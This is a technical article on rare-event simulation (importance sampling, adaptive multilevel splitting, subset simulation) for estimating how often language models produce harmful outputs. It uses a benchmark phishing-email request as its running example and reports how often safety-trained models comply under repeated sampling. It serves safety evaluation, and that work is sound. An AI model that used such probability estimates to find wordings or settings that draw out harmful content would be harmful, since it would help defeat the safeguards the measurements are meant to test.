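# Rare-event simulation for estimating the probability of catastrophic language-model outputs

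## The probability to be estimated, and why plain sampling fails

Rare-event simulation estimates probabilities too small to measure by counting. It is a family of Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by running a random simulation many times. Engineers use it to estimate how often a telecommunications network goes down, insurers use it to estimate the chance of ruin, and chemists and physicists use it to study transitions that a direct simulation would almost never reach. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues name two main families of technique in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*. Splitting copies the simulations that have come closest to the event and discards others. Importance sampling simulates from a distribution changed to make the event common, then corrects the estimate for that change.

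Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models, mainly because people use the models so heavily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message occurs about 2,500 times a day. Far smaller probabilities also matter when a single occurrence could do great damage.

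### How a response gets its probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The program running the model then draws one token at random from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. For a prompt c and a response x made of the tokens x₁ to xₘ, the probability of the whole response is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

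P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₘ | c, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

Anyone who can run the model and read its token probabilities can compute the probability of a given response. It is nearly always tiny, even for an ordinary response. If each token in a 200-token response had an even chance, the response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A rare event here is a set of responses, such as all those that contain working instructions for a fraud, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the responses in the set. Nobody can compute that sum directly, because there are too many possible responses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences for GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

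The definition of the probability includes the sampling settings. At temperature 1, the program samples each token from the model's unmodified probabilities. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same response. An event with probability 10⁻⁴ at temperature 1 may be impossible at temperature 0.

### Three probabilities for one phishing email

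StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful queries, includes a request for help with a deceptive email that tricks people into giving away their banking details. Suppose the event is that the model writes the email. A judge (a rule, a classifier or another model) decides which responses count, and for now its decisions define the event, including any that are wrong. Even with the event defined this way, "the probability that the model writes the phishing email" can mean at least three things.

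The fixed-prompt probability is the share of responses to this one prompt, over unlimited repetitions, that contain the email. The wording of the request stays constant, so all the randomness comes from sampling tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call this probability query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put all 313 queries, with no jailbreak, to five safety-trained models of modest size. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy response to 1.6% of the queries, but when they drew 10,000 responses per query at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Even a hundred refusals are therefore poor evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request.

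For the random-prompt probability, the prompt varies instead, and the response to each prompt is deterministic. Wu and Hilton (2024) study this quantity in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using greedy decoding and prompts drawn from a distribution that they specify exactly. For the phishing email, one could write a template with slots for the bank, the pretext and the tone, fill each slot at random, and estimate the probability that the resulting prompt makes the model comply. Because decoding is greedy, a given prompt yields the email either every time or never.

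The fixed-prompt and random-prompt probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a model writes the email once in 10,000 samples for every prompt in the template, but its greedy response is always a refusal. Its fixed-prompt probability is 10⁻⁴ for each prompt, and its random-prompt probability is zero. If instead the greedy response contains the email for one filled-in prompt in a million, the random-prompt probability is 10⁻⁶, but anyone who finds that prompt gets the email on every attempt under greedy decoding.

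The deployment rate involves both kinds of randomness. It is the average of the fixed-prompt probability over the prompts that users send. Multiplying it by the number of messages gives the expected number of events. Suppose users send a million messages a day, and a thousand of them ask for the phishing email in some form. If the average probability for those thousand is 10⁻⁴, the model will write the email about once every ten days. Angell and colleagues use a simpler example, in which users send a million queries a day and each has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The expected number of events is one a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

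One well-measured prompt probably can't stand in for the rest, because rewording a question can change the probability by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 produce 25 non-adversarial rewrites of nearly every query. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B. For one rewrite, which asks for the leading method of encouraging xenophobic stances, the estimate was 0.28. The smaller figure comes from importance sampling and is far too low for their comparison runs of 10,000 samples to confirm, so its exact value deserves little trust, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. If only one asker in 10,000 used the second wording, that wording alone would add 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ to the average, about 200 times the estimate for the original question.

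### What counting costs

Each of these quantities is the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, so the same arithmetic applies to all three. Only the meaning of a "run" changes. It can be a new response to the same prompt, a greedy response to a new prompt, or a random response to a new prompt.

Call the target probability p. Plain sampling runs the model n times, records 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not, and takes the average as its estimate. A single record has mean p and variance p(1 − p). If the runs are independent, the variance of the average is p(1 − p)/n. An error of 0.001 is small if p is one half and enormous if p is 10⁻⁶, so the useful measure is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p:

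relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) ÷ p = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, the relative error is very nearly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of hits. The accuracy of plain sampling therefore depends almost entirely on how many times the event occurs. A relative error of 10% requires 100 expected hits, or about 100/p runs. For p = 10⁻⁹, Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that this is 10¹¹ runs. At a thousand responses a second, they would take a little over three years for one wording of the phishing request.

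Ten per cent here means one standard deviation, which is a weaker statement than it may sound. To land within 10% of p in 95% of experiments, one needs about 384/p runs by the usual normal approximation. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, start from Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution; by that route the sufficient number is about 2,000/p. Many published examples settle for less. Liu and colleagues suggest on the order of 10⁶ samples for an event of probability 10⁻⁵, which means ten expected hits and a relative error of 32%. With ten hits in 10,000 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval goes from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, nearly a factor of four from end to end. (Angell and colleagues give this interval too, with a slip in the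 exponent of the upper limit.)

Once the expected number of hits falls below one, even the relative error no longer describes a typical result. Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and each experiment consists of 10,000 runs. In about 99% of experiments the event never occurs, so the estimate is zero. In nearly all the others it occurs once, giving an estimate of 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times too high. The estimator is unbiased, but no single experiment gives an estimate close to p. Wu and Hilton likewise point out that one cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ when the estimate is nearly always 0.

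A run of zeros still puts an upper bound on p. The chance of seeing no event in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Surgeons know the formula as a caution against reading too much into a record with no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for operations in which a complication has not yet happened, provided there are more than 30 cases.

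If the model refuses the phishing request in all 10,000 runs, the fixed-prompt probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. If users sent that same request a million times a day, this bound would still allow nearly 300 phishing emails daily. The bound applies only to that wording, at those sampling settings, as scored by that judge. Bounding a probability takes about 1/33 as many runs as measuring it, but the number of runs still grows as 1/p.

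| Target probability | Runs for one expected hit | Event-free runs for a 95% bound at that level | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |

### How to judge a better estimator

Any replacement for plain sampling produces a number Z from each run, which need not be 0 or 1, and averages these numbers. The usual minimum requirement is that the estimator be unbiased, meaning that the expected value of Z equals p. Unbiasedness rules out systematic error but guarantees little else. Plain sampling is unbiased, yet in the example above it still gives zero in 99 experiments out of 100.

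The stronger criteria concern how the spread of Z behaves as the event becomes rarer. They apply to a family of events, indexed by a rarity parameter, whose probabilities shrink towards zero, such as a queue overflowing an ever larger buffer. An estimator has bounded relative error if the standard deviation of Z divided by p stays below some fixed constant however small p becomes. The number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy then stays bounded as well. Plain sampling fails this criterion because its relative error per run is √((1 − p)/p), which grows without bound as p approaches zero.

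Logarithmic efficiency, also called asymptotic optimality, is weaker and easier to achieve. It requires that

log E[Z²] ÷ log p → 2 as p → 0

The best possible ratio is 2, because E[Z²] cannot be smaller than p². Plain sampling has E[Z²] = p and a ratio of 1. The criterion allows the required number of runs to grow as p shrinks, but more slowly than any fixed power of 1/p. According to L'Ecuyer and colleagues, the variance divided by p² typically grows as a polynomial in log(1/p). If it equaled the square of ln(1/p), estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 10% would take about 43,000 runs, compared with 10¹¹ for plain sampling. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, remark that importance-sampling estimators whose relative variance grows this slowly are not easy to construct in practice.

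Neither property determines how accurate an estimator is for a given number of runs. An estimator whose relative error per run is 1,000 at every p has bounded relative error, yet it needs 10⁸ runs to reach a relative error of 10%. That is a thousand times fewer than plain sampling needs at p = 10⁻⁹, but a hundred times more at p = 10⁻⁴. Which method needs fewer runs depends on constants that neither property specifies. Both properties also describe a limit as p goes to zero, whereas someone testing a language model has one model, one prompt and one event, and therefore a single p. Bai and colleagues say that the rarity parameter is there for modelling purposes. One can construct a family of events for a language model, for instance by raising the threshold on a toxicity score, but proving either property would then require knowing how the model's probabilities behave across that family.

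Confidence intervals raise a separate problem, because in practice the variance has to be estimated from the same runs as the mean. L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that an estimator can have a very low variance that is nearly impossible to measure. In one of their examples, a machine has two types of component and two components of each type, and the event is that both components of one type are down before the machine returns to full working order. The event has probability of about ε⁶ for a small number ε. Their importance-sampling scheme almost always returns nearly the right value, and its relative error tends to zero as ε shrinks. But with a probability of about ε¹², a run takes an unusual path and returns a value too large by a factor of ε⁻⁴. For ε = 0.1, one run in a trillion is too large by a factor of 10,000. These runs add next to nothing to the variance, but they make the fourth moment,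 which governs how well the variance can be estimated, grow without bound relative to p⁴. Sampling the unusual path more often fixes the problem, but that requires knowing that the path exists.

Bai and colleagues argue that the same criteria can be too strict because they rely on variance. Suppose the event can happen in two ways, one much more probable than the other, and an importance sampler concentrates on the more probable one. A sample will rarely land in the other region, but when it does it may carry a huge weight, so the theoretical variance is large. With a realistic number of runs, probably no sample will land there, and the estimate will still be close to p. They prove that this holds under certain conditions on the tails of the distribution, provided the number of runs does not grow exponentially with the rarity parameter. They offer their criterion as a complement to the older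 ones and warn of underestimation. This risk is especially important for language models, because nobody has a list of the ways a model might produce a harmful response or knows which is the most probable.

These comparisons ignore how much computing each run takes. Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, give a theoretical basis for a rule that Hammersley and Handscomb proposed in 1964: efficiency is inversely proportional to the variance multiplied by the work required. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and a new method has a relative variance of 100 per run, compared with a million for plain sampling. The new method then needs 10,000 times fewer runs for the same precision. If each run takes 50 times as much computing, the gain in efficiency is a factor of 200. One-time computing, such as training a second model, reduces this gain further, especially when the number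 of runs is small. The rule also uses only the average computing time per run. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that if running times vary enough, the chance of finishing even one run within a fixed time limit may go to zero as the event gets rarer.

### Reweighting and Markov chains

Two standard tools underlie most of the attempts to do better. The importance-sampling identity is a single line of algebra. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts response x as the event and 0 otherwise, and let Q be a proposal, a changed distribution over responses. Then

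p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

where both sums run over all responses. The right-hand side is an average under Q, so one can draw responses from Q, multiply each hit by its importance weight P(x)/Q(x), and average. The result is unbiased as long as Q gives some probability to every response that belongs to the event and that the original model could produce. If a proposal produced the phishing email in half its runs, always with the same weight, 100 runs would give a relative error of 10% for any p. The ideal proposal draws only hits, in proportion to their original probability, and every run then returns exactly p; but to write it down one must already know p. Real proposals have uneven weights, and long responses make this worse, because the weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token, as Yang and colleagues stress. If the proposal and the model differ by 5%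 at each token, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 17,000 after 200 tokens.

The other tool, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, draws samples from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. That is the usual situation with rare events: P(x)h(x) is easy to compute for any one response, while the constant that would turn it into a probability distribution is 1/p. The algorithm, which goes back to work at Los Alamos in the early 1950s, builds a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. From the current state x it draws a candidate y from some rule K(y | x), for instance by rewriting part of a phishing email. Writing f for the target up to its constant, it moves to y with probability

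min{1, [f(y) K(x | y)] ÷ [f(x) K(y | x)]}

and otherwise stays at x. The unknown constant cancels in the ratio, and if the chain can reach every part of the target, its states come to follow the target distribution. They are not independent draws, however, and the early ones depend on the starting point, so users normally discard them. The chain can also look healthy while missing most of the target. Robert (2015), in *The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm*, runs one for 10,000 steps on a distribution with several separate peaks. With small steps it takes more than 9,000 different values and properly explores only one peak. Running it for longer takes time that extra processors do not easily save, since, as *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes, the algorithm is not naturally parallel. And a chain that works perfectly still delivers only examples of the event. To get from those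 examples to p takes a further device, such as a sequence of easier events leading up to the rare one.

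## Multilevel splitting and the variance of its estimates

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study particle transmission and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth used it to study the shapes of long molecules. A simulated particle rarely crosses a thick shield, but one that is already halfway through has a much better chance. It is therefore more efficient to copy the particles that get halfway and concentrate the computation on them.

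The method needs a score, a number that says how close an output is to the event, and a series of increasing levels on that score. Passing the last level means that the event has occurred. Every output that passes a level has also passed all the lower ones, so the target probability is exactly a product:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ, where pₖ = P(pass level k | passed level k − 1)

If there are nine levels, and one in ten of the outputs that pass each level also passes the next, starting with one in ten of all outputs passing the first, then p is 10⁻⁹. Each factor is only 0.1, which is not hard to estimate by counting. The hard part is getting samples that have passed the previous level, and the versions of splitting differ mainly in how they do this.

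### Fixed levels and independent samples

Suppose for now that independent samples are available at every level. Draw N of them from the outputs that passed level k − 1, and estimate pₖ by the fraction that also pass level k. The estimate of p is the product of these fractions. Because the fractions are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, and the estimate is unbiased. The mean square of each fraction, divided by pₖ², is 1 + (1 − pₖ)/(Npₖ). Multiplying these terms over the levels and subtracting 1 gives the relative variance:

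∏ [1 + (1 − pₖ)/(Npₖ)] − 1 ≈ Σ (1 − pₖ)/(Npₖ)

When the level probabilities are multiplied together, their relative variances only add. With nine levels, each with a probability of one in ten, and N = 1,000 draws per level, each level contributes 0.009 to the relative variance. The total is 0.081, and its square root gives a relative error of about 28% from 9,000 draws. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion draws for the same relative error.

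The variance depends heavily on where the levels are placed. If one of the nine factors were 10⁻⁵, its term alone would add about 100 to the relative variance, giving a relative error of about 1,000%. For a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when all the factors are equal, as Bréhier (2015) notes in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*. As the number of levels grows, the relative variance falls towards −ln(p)/N, but the number of draws also grows. Making the factors equal requires knowing how the score is distributed far out in its tail, which is more or less what the simulation is meant to estimate.

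### Splitting a process as it unfolds

Many random systems develop step by step, and their future depends on the past only through their present state. A language model's response is such a process if the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. A natural way to get samples that have passed a level is to restart the process from the state where an earlier sample passed it.

Multilevel splitting starts N particles from the initial state and follows each until it reaches the first level or ends. The fraction that reach the level estimates p₁. The algorithm saves the state of each successful particle at the moment it crossed. It then starts N new particles from saved states chosen at random, continues them with fresh random numbers, and records the fraction that reach the second level. It repeats this through the last level and multiplies the fractions.

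In a common variant, every particle that crosses a level splits into R copies, each with 1/R of its weight. The expected population is multiplied by Rpₖ at each level. If pₖ = 0.1, the population doubles at each level with R = 20 but soon dies out with R = 2. Glasserman and co-authors wrote about multilevel splitting in 1999, and Bréhier counts RESTART, from the early 1990s, among the methods built on the same product.

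Splitting samples every continuation from the unaltered model and only chooses which partial outputs to continue, so it needs no importance weights. It can also work without access to token probabilities, as long as one can resume generation from a given piece of text. However, particles restarted from the same saved state are not independent, because they share a past, so the variance formula above understates the variance of the estimate.

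### Letting the particles set the levels

Cérou and Guyader proposed in 2007 to find the levels during the run. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, repeatedly discards the worst particles and uses their scores as the levels. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, set out the steps for a process that moves in discrete time:

1. Run N particles from start to finish and record the highest score that each one reaches on the way. Set the running estimate to 1.
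2. Find the lowest of these N highest scores and call it z. Discard all particles, K in number, whose highest score is z, and multiply the running estimate by 1 − K/N.
3. Replace each discarded particle. Pick a survivor at random, copy its path up to the first moment its score exceeds z, and simulate the rest afresh.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every particle has reached the final level. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of particles in which the event really occurred.

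If K is always 1 and every particle at the final level counts as a hit, the estimate after J rounds is (1 − 1/N)ᴶ. If all N particles tie in any round, none is left to copy and the run returns zero.

Mishandling tied scores can severely bias the estimate. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, tested two shortcuts on a drifting random walk whose target probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, using 100 particles. When they discarded exactly one particle per round even if others tied with it, the average estimate was 1.4 × 10⁻¹², nearly a hundred times too low. When they also allowed tied particles to serve as parents, the average was about half the true value. They chose a large time step to make the bias easy to see; as the step shrinks, ties become rare and the bias disappears. A coarse score on text, such as a judge's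 rating from 1 to 10, would produce ties constantly.

The last multiplication in step 4 can also cause problems. Bréhier and Lelièvre consider events that depend on where the process is at a fixed final time. If the score is the same quantity measured earlier, particles can pass the threshold midway and then fall back. Every particle can reach the top level and still end below it, in which case the run returns zero. They avoid this with scores that depend on both time and state, built so that a particle reaches the top level exactly when the event occurs. A judge that grades only complete responses poses a similar problem, since a response can look worse half-written than it does when finished.

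### The variance in the ideal case

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) derive the variance of the adaptive method in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*. They assume that the highest score has a continuous distribution, so ties never occur, and that each replacement is an independent draw from the exact distribution of particles that exceed z.

The algorithm uses only the ranking of the scores, so each score can be relabelled as minus the logarithm of the probability of exceeding it. On this scale the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the event begins at −ln p, which is 20.7 for p = 10⁻⁹. The lowest of N such scores is itself exponential, with mean 1/N. Suppose each round replaces only the particle with the lowest score, z. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so after the replacement all N scores, measured from z,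 again follow the same distribution. Each round therefore raises the lowest score by an independent exponential amount with mean 1/N. The number of rounds needed to reach −ln p, J, then has a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p.

For a Poisson variable with mean λ, the expected value of sᴶ is exp(λ(s − 1)). Setting s = 1 − 1/N gives exactly p, so the estimate is unbiased. Setting s = (1 − 1/N)² gives the mean square, p² × p^(−1/N). Hence

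relative variance = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ −ln(p)/N

With p = 10⁻⁹ and N = 1,000, the relative variance is 0.0209 and the relative error is about 14%. The adaptive method uses roughly 21,700 draws, made up of 1,000 initial draws and an average of 20,723 replacements. Plain sampling needs about 4.8 × 10¹⁰ draws for the same precision. Nine fixed levels, each with a conditional probability of one in ten, would need about 35,000, partly because that scheme draws a whole new sample at each level, whereas the adaptive method keeps its survivors.

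The computation needed for a given precision grows roughly as the square of ln(1/p), which is slow enough for logarithmic efficiency. The table compares the two methods at a relative error of 10%.

| Target probability | Plain samples | Draws in idealised splitting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 9,500 | about 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 21,000 | about 4,900 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 45,000 | about 2.2 million |

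These ratios compare only the number of draws and don't account for the compute each draw takes. A replacement can take less compute than a full run because it copies part of an existing path. But the program must compute the score all along the path, which for text may require a second model. If each draw took 100 times as much compute as a plain sample, splitting would have no advantage at a probability of 10⁻⁴ but would still be about 22,000 times more efficient at 10⁻⁹.

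The second assumption is more serious, because exact independent draws from the outputs above a level are rarely available. In practice, one copies a survivor and continues it, or perturbs it with a Markov chain, and the new sample is correlated with its parent or only approximately follows the right distribution. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset describe performance in the ideal case as the best one could hope for.

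Discarding one particle at a time also requires about 20,700 sequential rounds. Discarding 100 out of 1,000 cuts this to about 200 rounds, each with 100 replacements that can run in parallel, and raises the relative variance only from 0.021 to about 0.022. Another option is to run many small populations independently and average their estimates. This is valid because each estimate is unbiased, but very small populations give strongly skewed estimates. With ten particles and p = 10⁻⁹, the relative error of a run is about 260%, and the median estimate is only a third of the true value. A few very high estimates bring the average up to p.

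### What happens with many particles

The skew disappears as the population size N grows. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015) prove this for the idealised version in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*. They show that the error of the estimate, multiplied by √N, approaches a normal distribution with variance −p² ln p, whatever fixed number of particles each round discards. This justifies the usual confidence intervals for large N. It is unclear how large N must be, because they do not know the speed of convergence and say that it may depend on p.

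Cérou and Guyader prove a central limit theorem without assuming independent replacements. Their method keeps a fixed proportion of the particles in each round and produces the new ones with Markov chains, so some correlation remains. They find that the adaptive method has the same variance in the limit as a method whose levels are fixed in advance at the best positions. Learning the levels from the data therefore doesn't reduce precision when N is large, and the only extra computation is sorting the particles.

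In their formula, N times the relative variance equals the sum of (1 − pₖ)/pₖ over the levels, as for independent samples, plus additional nonnegative terms. Each additional term measures how much the particles at one stage differ in their chances of reaching the event. If a few particles have much better chances than the rest, the estimate depends on how many of those few happened to be sampled.

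The theorem applies to continuous spaces and to scores with a continuous density near each level. No score on token sequences has such a density, so for language models the formula helps identify the sources of error but does not prove how large they are.

### Unbiased with any score

Unbiasedness requires much less. Bréhier and colleagues (2015) prove that splitting in time gives an unbiased estimate for any score, any number of particles and any minimum number of discards per round. Their result requires that the process moves in discrete steps, every path that realises the event exceeds the final level, the program treats ties as in the steps above, and the run ends after finitely many rounds. It does not require continuity or independent replacements.

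The proof is based on the total weight of the particles. When a round discards K of N particles, it multiplies the weight of each survivor by (N − K)/N. The K replacements are copies of survivors chosen at random, so each survivor has N/(N − K) descendants on average, counting itself, and the two factors cancel. The original model generates each replacement's new ending, so a copied path has the same chance of reaching the event as its parent had at the moment of copying. The expected value of the final estimate therefore stays the same from round to round (it is a martingale), and at the start it equals p.

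The score determines which particles the program copies, but the compensation for copying is correct whichever ones it picks, so a poor score cannot bias the estimate. It can, however, make the variance very large. For example, a score might be 0 until the event occurs and 1 afterwards. If none of the N initial particles hits the event, they all tie and the run returns zero. If M of them hit it, the run discards the others and returns M/N. This is plain sampling, which is unbiased but useless here for the reasons given earlier.

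### The committor

Cérou and Guyader's extra terms suggest that, with a good score, particles that score the same should have the same chance of reaching the event. The committor has this property by definition, because it is the probability of reaching the event from the present state. For a half-written response, it is the total probability, under the model, of all continuations that end in the event.

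For a process that moves continuously, the committor makes splitting in time ideal. Suppose a particle's committor is c and the next level is z, with z larger than c. To reach the event, the particle must first pass through z, where its chance of success is z. So c is z times the probability of reaching z, and that probability is c/z. It depends only on the particle's score, so any two particles at the same level are interchangeable, and continuing a copy of one is as good as drawing a new particle from the exact conditional distribution. Bréhier and colleagues therefore include the committor in their idealised analysis, and the variance formula p^(−1/N) − 1 applies. A language model moves one token at a time and may jump well past a level, so for text the formula would hold only approximately, even with a perfect score.

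Nobody knows the committor in practice. Its value at the starting state is p, so anyone who could compute it would not need to simulate. An approximation can still be very useful, and it need not be accurate as a probability. Adaptive splitting uses only the order of the scores, so any score that ranks partial outputs in the same order as the committor leads to the same run, even if it overstates every value a thousandfold. A score can do a lot of harm, however, if it gives the same value to states with very different committor values.

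### How a misleading score makes most runs too low

Suppose a tester applies splitting to the phishing request and sets the first level at any mention of a bank in the opening sentence. One response in ten passes because it starts by warning the user about bank fraud, and one in 100,000 of these warnings goes on to include the email. In addition, one response in 100,000 passes because it opens with the first line of the email, and nine in ten of those finish it. The warnings contribute 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ and the direct openings contribute 10⁻⁵ × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the target probability p is 10⁻⁵.

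In 99% of runs with 1,000 particles, none opens with the email. All the particles that pass the first level are then warnings, and even if the later levels work perfectly, the run returns about 10⁻⁶, ten times too low. In the other 1% of runs, there is usually one direct opening, and the estimate averages about 9 × 10⁻⁴, ninety times too high. The average over all runs is 10⁻⁵, as the theorem requires. But a tester who makes 100 runs has a 37% chance of seeing only low estimates, which will be close together and give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. For the direct openings, splitting does no better than plain sampling, which would also produce an average of one in 100,000 responses.

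A better score would help if the rare opening develops gradually. Suppose its first line has five words, and the model generates each with probability 1/10. The committor then rises about tenfold with each word, and a run that splits on it keeps the responses with the right first word, then those with the right first two, and so on. No score could help if a single improbable token determined whether the opening occurred, because there would be no intermediate stage at which to split.

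Bréhier and colleagues measured the same effect in a simulation of a particle that moves at random between two valleys connected by an upper and a lower channel. The rare event is reaching the far valley before returning to the near one. In one setting, where the upper channel accounts for about 70% of the event's probability, they made two million runs with each of two scores, using 100 particles per run. When the score was the distance from the near valley, the runs divided about evenly between the channels, gave similar estimates for both, and averaged 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ overall. When the score was the horizontal position, 98% of the non-zero runs used only the lower channel and averaged 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a third of the true value. Fewer than one in a thousand used only the upper channel, and these averaged 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, more than a thousand times too high.

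Choosing the score that gave the most nonzero estimates would have meant choosing the wrong one, the horizontal position, which gave a nonzero estimate in 99% of runs, compared with 81% for the distance. An average over many runs can still be unreliable. At a lower temperature, where the event is rarer, the 100 largest of six million estimates made with a third score contributed about nine tenths of the average.

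Researchers call this "apparent bias" because the estimates look biased until one of the rare, very large values appears. Bréhier and colleagues attribute it to scores under which the mix of routes changes from level to level. In the phishing example, direct openings make up one in 10,000 of the responses that pass the first level but nine in ten of those that contain the email. By the level where direct openings gain their advantage, the run has usually lost them or never had any. Copying makes this worse because the final particles may descend from very few of the original ones; in one run, all 20 descended from two.

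Because the estimate of p has the same expected value for every score, Bréhier and colleagues recommend using several scores and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. In their coldest setting, the intervals for three scores still did not overlap after six million runs, so the estimates were not yet reliable. Overlap does not show as clearly that estimates are reliable, because several scores can all miss the same route.

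## Subset simulation and the variance of its estimates

Splitting in time copies the start of an output and simulates a new continuation for each copy, so it needs a process that unfolds in steps. Subset simulation uses the same product of level probabilities but copies complete samples and alters them with a Markov chain. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and tested it on an oscillator driven by random noise and on a five-story building in an earthquake.

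In a typical problem of this kind, a sample is a list of about a thousand random numbers that determine how the ground shakes. The score is the largest sideways drift between two floors, and the event is a drift above some safety limit. Computing one score takes a full simulation of the structure, so engineers measure how much computation a method needs by the number of scores it computes.

### The algorithm

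Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the steps. With 1,000 samples per level and a level probability of 10%, they are:

1. Draw 1,000 independent samples from the original distribution and compute their scores.
2. Place the level midway between the 100th and 101st highest scores. The estimated probability of passing it is then 0.1 by construction.
3. Start a Markov chain from each of the 100 samples above the level and run it for nine steps. Reject any move that falls below the level and repeat the current sample instead. The 100 starting points (seeds) and the 900 new states make up the next 1,000 samples.
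4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 of the 1,000 samples belong to the event. The estimate is 0.1 for each level passed, multiplied together, times the fraction of the final samples that belong to the event.

These chains need no warm-up period because their seeds are the samples that have just passed the level. The seeds already follow the target distribution almost exactly, so the algorithm can use every state of each chain.

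Zuev's first example is the event that two independent standard Gaussian variables add up to more than 9, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. One run with nine levels and 9,100 samples gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. He then added up 1,000 Gaussian variables instead of two, with 3,000 samples per level. The average of 100 runs stayed close to the exact probability, while plain sampling with the same number of samples began to give unreliable estimates for probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

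### Moving in a thousand dimensions

An ordinary random walk would be impractical for the second example. The Metropolis algorithm normally proposes a change to all the inputs at once, then accepts or rejects the whole change. Suppose there are 1,000 independent standard Gaussian inputs, and the proposal adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The sum of their squares then grows from about 1,000 to about 2,000, which makes the candidate about e⁵⁰⁰ times less probable, so the chain almost never moves.

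Smaller steps raise the acceptance rate but make the chain explore more slowly. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) cites a theoretical result that, for Gaussian targets in d dimensions, the best standard deviation is about 2.4/√d, at which the chain accepts about 23% of moves. For 1,000 inputs, this standard deviation is 0.076, so the chain is still close to where it started after nine steps.

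Au and Beck's modified Metropolis step treats each input separately. For an input with current value a, it draws a candidate b from a symmetric distribution centred on a and accepts it with probability min{1, φ(b)/φ(a)}, where φ is the density of that input. If the symmetric distribution has standard deviation 1, about 70% of the inputs change at each step, however many there are. The algorithm then computes the score of the new list of inputs and keeps the list if the score is above the level.

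This procedure samples from the correct distribution. Let q be the density of proposing b from a, which equals that of proposing a from b. The density of being at a and moving to b is φ(a) × q × min{1, φ(b)/φ(a)}, or q × min{φ(a), φ(b)}. Swapping a and b gives the same expression, so moves in the two directions are equally likely and leave the distribution of each input unchanged. Because the inputs are independent, the same holds for the whole list, and rejecting every list below the level restricts the distribution to the part above it. Zuev calls independence crucial to the method but doesn't consider it a serious limitation in engineering, since simulation programs build their dependent quantities from independent random numbers.

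### How it relates to adaptive splitting

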